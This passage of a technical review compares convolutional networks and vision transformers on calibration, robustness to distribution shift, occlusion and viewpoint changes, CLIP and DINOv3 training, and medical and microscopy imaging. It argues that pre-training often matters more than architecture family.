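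Calibration can improve under distribution shift if a network was underconfident beforehand. Suppose a network is 85% accurate on ordinary pictures but its average confidence is only 75%. If a shift lowers accuracy to 70% and confidence to 68%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this pattern in ConvNeXt and in two recent transformers, BEiT and EVA, which were pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. On ImageNet-V2, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for these three networks but rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin.

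Both groups contain both families, so self-attention isn't what separates the groups. Pre-training may explain part of the difference. The Swin that Hekler and colleagues tested was trained only on ImageNet-1k, while the Swins in the earlier study were also trained on ImageNet-21k and behaved like the newer group.

Calibration also varies greatly between networks with the same name. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found ConvNeXt better calibrated than ViT on ordinary pictures, the reverse of the other two studies' results. All six networks in the table were pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet.

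| Study | ViT-B/16, accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16, calibration error (%) | ConvNeXt-B, accuracy (%) | ConvNeXt-B, calibration error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinto and colleagues | 78.0 | 1.4 | 85.5 | 2.9 |
| Hekler and colleagues | 81.8 | 3.8 | 86.2 | 9.4 |
| Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5 | 4.3 | 85.5 | 2.5 |

ViT-B/16's calibration error triples from the first row to the last, and ConvNeXt-B's ranges from 2.5% to 9.4%. Any differences in how the studies binned answers are unlikely to explain variation this large. Nobody could predict from these numbers which family will be better calibrated in the next study.

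The result can also depend on how calibration is measured. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) compares a ViT with a ResNet on 1,000 ImageNet images at different brightness levels. The ViT is better calibrated at every level by one measure, but by another, the better network depends on the brightness level.

Much of the calibration error on familiar data is also easy to correct. Hekler and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out pictures. It reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary pictures from 9.4% to 1.6%. But temperature scaling can make the error worse on severely corrupted pictures, and it raised EVA's by 3.4 points at the highest severity.

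*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of 420 models trained for eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a wildlife camera in a different region. Models fine-tuned from large pre-trained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Five of the six architectures trained from scratch were convolutional, while most of the pre-trained networks were transformers, so a reader comparing only architectures could easily mistake the benefit of pre-training for a benefit of self-attention.

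### Recognising likely mistakes

A network can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence does little to help a user find its mistakes. Pinto and colleagues use the prediction rejection ratio to measure how much it helps. The ratio is 100% if the network is least confident on exactly the pictures it gets wrong, 0% if its confidence is no better than chance at finding them, and negative if it tends to be more confident when wrong.

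ViT-L/16 scored 76.0% on ordinary pictures, and ConvNeXt-XL scored 74.4%. The two networks scored almost the same on sketches, and ViT-L/16 led by about two points on ImageNet-V2. These results barely changed with the recommended preprocessing, so they are reasonable evidence of a small advantage for ViT-L/16.

The scores on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are much less stable. On ImageNet-R, Swin-L was the only network with a positive score, at 36.5%. With the recommended preprocessing, its score was −25.4%, although its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. On ImageNet-A, Swin-L's score fell from 56.5% to −10.8% and ViT-B/16's rose from 11.5% to 49.5%.

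The negative scores are also hard to reconcile with the calibration results. On ImageNet-R, ViT-L/16 had a calibration error of 3.1% and a rejection ratio of −34.1%. An error that low means that accuracy stays close to confidence in most bins. Answers given with 90% confidence should then be right more often than answers given with 40% confidence, which would make the ratio positive. Both numbers could be correct if nearly all of the network's confidence values were close together, but that would be unusual. Pinto and colleagues take the contrast as a reason to report both measures. It is safer to conclude that the rejection ratios on these two sets can't support any ranking.

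### Hidden, small and rotated objects

The shifted versions of ImageNet mix many changes. Ruiz and colleagues instead used a simulator to change one thing at a time. They placed 92 digital objects, such as cups and hammers, in a kitchen scene under 27 kinds of lighting. They rotated each object, shrank it, moved the camera, or slid another object in front of it, which produced 272,000 pictures.

All five ConvNeXts were more accurate on these pictures than the matching Swins.

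| Pair | Pre-training | ConvNeXt (%) | Swin (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny | ImageNet-1k only | 24.7 | 21.1 |
| Small | ImageNet-1k only | 27.7 | 22.1 |
| Base | ImageNet-1k only | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Base | ImageNet-22k | 34.0 | 31.5 |
| Large | ImageNet-22k | 43.1 | 36.3 |

Some of this gap might come from how well each network copes with computer graphics in general. To separate that from the effect of each change, Ruiz and colleagues counted only the pictures that a network classified correctly under easy conditions:

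share kept = pictures still classified correctly after the change / pictures classified correctly before it

An answer was correct on this measure if the right label was among the network's top five. ConvNeXt recognised more objects under easy conditions, so its share probably covers some harder objects, which makes the measure unlikely to favour it.

ConvNeXt was generally better with unusual viewpoints. Objects were much harder for both families to recognise from directly above, but every ConvNeXt kept a larger share of its performance than the matching Swin, and the large ConvNeXt kept about 73%. ConvNeXt also did better on average when the object turned or the camera circled it. The gap was larger when the camera moved, which also changes the light on the object, so ConvNeXt may also handle lighting changes better.

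On small objects, ConvNeXt did far better than Swin in three of the five model pairs. In the other two, the tiny and base models trained only on ImageNet-1k, the networks performed similarly, with Swin slightly ahead on very small objects.

Swin handled hidden objects better than ConvNeXt. The two families were close when the obstacle covered only part of the object, but when it was directly in front, every Swin kept a larger share of its accuracy than the ConvNeXt it was paired with. Ruiz and colleagues also repeated Naseer and colleagues' test of images with missing patches. ConvNeXt did not collapse as ResNet-50 had, and kept much of its accuracy with half of the picture missing. Swin was only slightly ahead up to that point, but clearly ahead when more patches were missing.

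This is a plausible strength of self-attention, but the advantage is large only when most of the image is missing. The simulated results also come from a small set of household objects in one room.

### Training on labels and training on captions

Vishniakov and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with ViT instead of Swin. Their main ViT uses the DeiT-III training recipe, so it matches ConvNeXt-B's accuracy of 85.5% on ordinary pictures. They also compared two CLIP networks trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Without fine-tuning, the ConvNeXt scored 66.3% and the ViT scored 67.0%.

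The two families had about the same average accuracy over seven ImageNet variants with either kind of training. The paper's conclusion still lists robustness among the advantages of ConvNeXt trained on labels, which fits the other tests better than it fits this average. Each table cell gives ConvNeXt's result first.

| Training and size | Synthetic pictures, accuracy (%) | Pictures enlarged threefold, accuracy (%) | Shape bias (%) | Calibration error on ImageNet-R (%) |
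| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels, base | 32.2 / 29.4 | 68.5 / 54.8 | 33.3 / 39.8 | 2.8 / 4.1 |
| Labels, large | 34.6 / 34.3 | 70.7 / 60.1 | 39.8 / 51.3 | 2.2 / 3.7 |
| Labels, huge | 35.6 / 36.9 | 71.5 / 59.6 | 41.3 / 57.1 | 2.3 / 3.7 |
| Captions, base | 27.0 / 25.2 | 33.3 / 36.1 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 14.1 / 13.3 |
| Captions, large | 35.4 / 32.9 | 50.6 / 41.4 | 56.9 / 53.9 | 8.0 / 9.4 |
| Captions, huge | 43.2 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 45.5 | 67.0 / 58.5 | 9.0 / 9.8 |

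ConvNeXt is usually better on synthetic pictures, which agrees with the results from the simulated kitchen. Its clearest advantage is on enlarged pictures, where the network receives only the middle of the scene. The base ConvNeXt trained on labels loses 17 points there, compared with 31 for the matching ViT.

In the shape bias column, the order of the two families depends on how the networks were trained. When they learn from labels, ViT has the stronger shape bias at every size, by up to 16 points. When they learn from captions, as in CLIP, the base networks are nearly equal, and the larger ConvNeXts lead by 3.0 and 8.5 points. Testing only networks trained on labels would therefore suggest that self-attention favours shape, while testing only large CLIP networks would suggest the opposite.

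The larger CLIP networks were trained on about two billion captioned pictures, so size and data changed together. The huge models are also less closely matched in size than the other pairs. The ViT has 632 million weights and the ConvNeXt 350 million, which makes ConvNeXt's lead in the last row more impressive.

CLIP comparisons that use an older convolutional network give different results. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests OpenAI's original CLIP networks, all trained on the same data, on corrupted images from six fields, including medicine and satellite imaging. The ViTs were much more accurate and more robust than the ResNets. Differences in training data can't explain this gap, but the ResNets' lack of ConvNeXt's design changes might.

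### Two families with the same teacher

*DINOv3* (2025) gives a more recent comparison on shared data. Its main model is a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights that learned from unlabelled pictures. The researchers then trained smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts to imitate it. ObjectNet, one of the tests, contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The results below are all for 512×512 pictures.

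| Student | Weights (millions) | Operations per picture (billions) | ImageNet with corrected labels (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 86 | 216 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 81 | 89.2 | 78.2 | 61.3 |
| ViT-L | 300 | 721 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 152 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 65.2 |

The base students have almost the same number of weights and the same ordinary accuracy, and each does better on one of the two shifted sets. ViT-L easily beats ConvNeXt-L on both sets, but it has 50% more weights and needs nearly five times as much computation. ConvNeXt has the advantage when models are matched by computation, since ConvNeXt-L needs less computation than ViT-B and beats it on both sets. The better family therefore depends on whether the user is short of memory, short of computing time, or wants the highest accuracy.

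The teacher is a transformer, and its answers might be easier for another transformer to imitate, but both families clearly benefited from it. At 256×256 pixels, a ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-22k labels scores 58.4% on ImageNet-R, while the DINOv3 version scores 81.3% despite slightly lower ordinary accuracy. Scores also vary widely among transformers. Four recent ViT-B models in the paper range from 68.4% to 80.6% on ImageNet-R, a spread eight times the gap between the two base students.

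Results are similar for adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks pre-trained networks after fine-tuning them to resist attacks. A ConvNeXt-B ranks first, followed by two networks that mix convolution with attention, and the best pure transformer ranks sixth. But the same ConvNeXt-B drops to eleventh with a different method of adversarial training.

### Tests outside ImageNet

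ConvNeXt's frequent lead over Swin could be peculiar to ImageNet, on which researchers developed both. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests whether networks can handle new combinations of familiar elements, and its results nearly reverse the ranking found on sketches and cartoons. Among networks trained from scratch, ConvNeXt-B scored 38.7% and Swin-B 46.1%, while two older convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, scored 51.5% and 61.3%.

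Both families can fail on scientific data. *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026) trains networks on simulated diffraction data from crystals and tests them on an augmented version. With one set of training data, a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 3.9% and a convolutional network's from 56.1% to 0.7%. With another, the transformer fell from 74.3% to 1.8% and the convolutional network from 73.5% to 3.2%. The transformer did better on the augmented data in the first case and the convolutional network did better in the second, but all of these accuracies are too low to be useful in practice.

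Blur has milder effects on pictures of cells from tissue samples. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), transformers were the most accurate on both clean and blurred pictures. Accuracy held up under mild blur and fell under strong blur in much the same way across architectures, so the transformers' lead on blurred pictures seems to come mostly from their higher accuracy on clean ones.

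One of the stronger claims for convolution comes from medical imaging. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. ResNet and ConvNeXt were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four datasets. When they corrupted the skin photographs, BEiT's results worsened least, but ConvNeXt still had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error. The researchers attribute convolution's advantage to its built-in bias toward local patterns, which suits the small details that doctors look for.

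These experiments can't establish that explanation, because the four networks also differ in pre-training. On the corrupted skin photographs, ConvNeXt and BEiT lost the unusual behaviour they had shown on ImageNet, and their calibration error rose with their classification error. Hekler and colleagues infer that the behaviour on ImageNet came from training, not architecture. Training could also explain the convolutional advantage on medical images.

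Graemer and Di Caprio (September 2026) tested this kind of explanation more directly in a microscopy benchmark, *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*. They re-examined an earlier report that convolutional networks are much better at classifying unstained cells. They used the same dataset but controlled the pre-training, and never put cells from one microscope image in both the training and test sets.

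| Network | Family | From scratch (%) | Pre-trained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B5 | Convolutional | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87.8 | 90.5 |
| ViT-S/8 | Transformer | – | 91.3 |
| EVA-02 | Transformer | – | 91.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | – | 90.0 |

Pre-training added about three points to each network that the study tested both with and without it. With pre-training, the best convolutional network and the best transformer differed by less than 0.1 points, and the families were also almost equal when trained from scratch. A pre-trained EfficientNet-B0, with 4 million weights, beat an EfficientNet-B5 seven times its size that was trained from scratch. The study ran each network only three times, which is too few to prove that the families are equal, but it did not find the large advantage that the earlier report found.

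Some design choices within a family did matter. ViT-S was 0.9 points more accurate with 8-pixel patches than with 16-pixel patches. Wang and colleagues had found that larger patches made a convolutional network more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. The best patch size for familiar cells might therefore be a poor choice for blurred or noisy ones.

Graemer and Di Caprio took their training and test cells from different images in the same collection, so their benchmark can't show which family would generalise better to images from another laboratory's microscope. The same limit applies to *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026), which finds that DINOv3's ConvNeXts detect changes between satellite images better than its ViTs, even when the ViTs were trained on satellite data.
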